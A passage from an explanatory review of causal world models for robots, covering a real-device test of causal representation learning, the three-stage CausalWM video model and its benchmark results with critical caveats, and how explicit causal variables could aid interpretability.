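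These assumptions matter in practice. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three methods of this general type, though not BISCUIT, on a real optical device. They controlled five factors: the brightness of red, green and blue lights and the angles of two polarising filters. They recorded the result with a camera and light sensors. None of the methods consistently recovered the factors.

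Gamella and colleagues gave one method 60,000 pictures, including some in which they had intervened on each of five factors. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.89 with the true factors when the pictures came from a simulator, but only 0.29 with real pictures. They think noise in the real device probably caused the drop, because the method assumes that the same factor values always produce the same picture. The real pictures did contain enough information, since a network trained with the true values as labels recovered all five factors reliably. A kitchen has far more than five factors, and researchers couldn't intervene on most of them.

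### Predicting motion and shape before the video

A simpler option is to choose the variables by hand. *CausalWM* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a video world model with 16 billion parameters that predicts the future in three stages. It first generates optical flow, which records how each point in the picture moves, then pointmaps, which give each pixel's position in three dimensions, and finally the video itself. Later stages can attend to earlier ones but not the other way round. Existing software extracts flow and pointmaps from ordinary videos, so the researchers needed no manual labels. They kept about 20,000 of an initial 31,000 hours of video.

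CausalWM ranked first of 36 models on TriWorldBench, which tests how well a model predicts the views from three cameras given a robot's actions. It scored 66.04, and the next model scored 65.66. On the robot part of PAI-Bench, where another model answers questions about the generated videos, CausalWM scored 89.9 with prompts that Xu and colleagues had rewritten for it, and NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super scored 89.7. CausalWM scored 88.86 in a separate test with the same number of denoising steps, so its 0.2-point lead is weak evidence that it is the better model.

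These scores don't show that the intermediate stages help, because Xu and colleagues report no scored comparison with the same model trained without them. For TriWorldBench, they also used a version that didn't have to predict the arm's motion, because it received rendered videos of that motion calculated from the robot's known geometry and joint positions. In another test, the model scored higher on PAI-Bench with one denoising step per stage than with twenty (88.84 versus 86.54), and generation was about five times faster. The flow and pointmaps may make the last stage easier, as Xu and colleagues suggest, but a model without the intermediate stages might also do well with few steps.

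The word "causal" here refers mainly to the order of generation. A push on a can causes both the optical flow and the future video, rather than the flow causing the video. The can's response depends on its weight and friction, which CausalWM doesn't represent explicitly. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't try to identify unknown causal factors. The last stage also receives the current picture and the instruction, so it could generate the video without using the predicted flow. A direct test would be to reverse the flow around a can and check whether the can in the video then moves the other way.

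### What an interpreter could do with such a model

Suppose a world model has an explicit variable for whether a can is full. It predicts a 30% chance that the can will slip when a robot lifts it quickly, but the can slips far more often. A researcher weighs the can and finds that it is full, although the model had set the variable to 0. The researcher changes it to 1 and runs the prediction again. If the prediction rises to 70%, the equation for slipping is right and the error came from perception. If it stays at 30%, the equation is wrong. With an unlabelled latent state, the researcher would first have to find where the model stores the can's weight, if it stores it at all.

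The researcher could also predict the result of a lift that the robot has never tried. The prediction's accuracy would depend on how well the equation holds outside the training data. The researcher would still need interchange interventions to check whether the model uses the variable labelled "full".

However, a useful model may have no such variables. V-JEPA 2 represents a ball's direction across dozens of dimensions, and an agent whose causal knowledge was spread out in the same way could still meet the conditions of Richens and Everitt's theorem. Forcing a model to use a short list of variables could also make it worse if the list leaves something out. For example, position, speed and weight may be enough to describe a can, but there is no obvious short list for a crumpled towel.

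*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared models that were given a correct causal graph with models that were not. When both observed the full state and had the same training data, their predictions in new conditions were equally accurate. The graph did help when the models observed only part of the state or when the layout changed, both of which are common for robots. But the paper also concludes that learning robust causal representations from correlated, low-level sensor readings is "practically intractable" when the number of interventions is limited, and a robot with a camera usually has to learn under those conditions.
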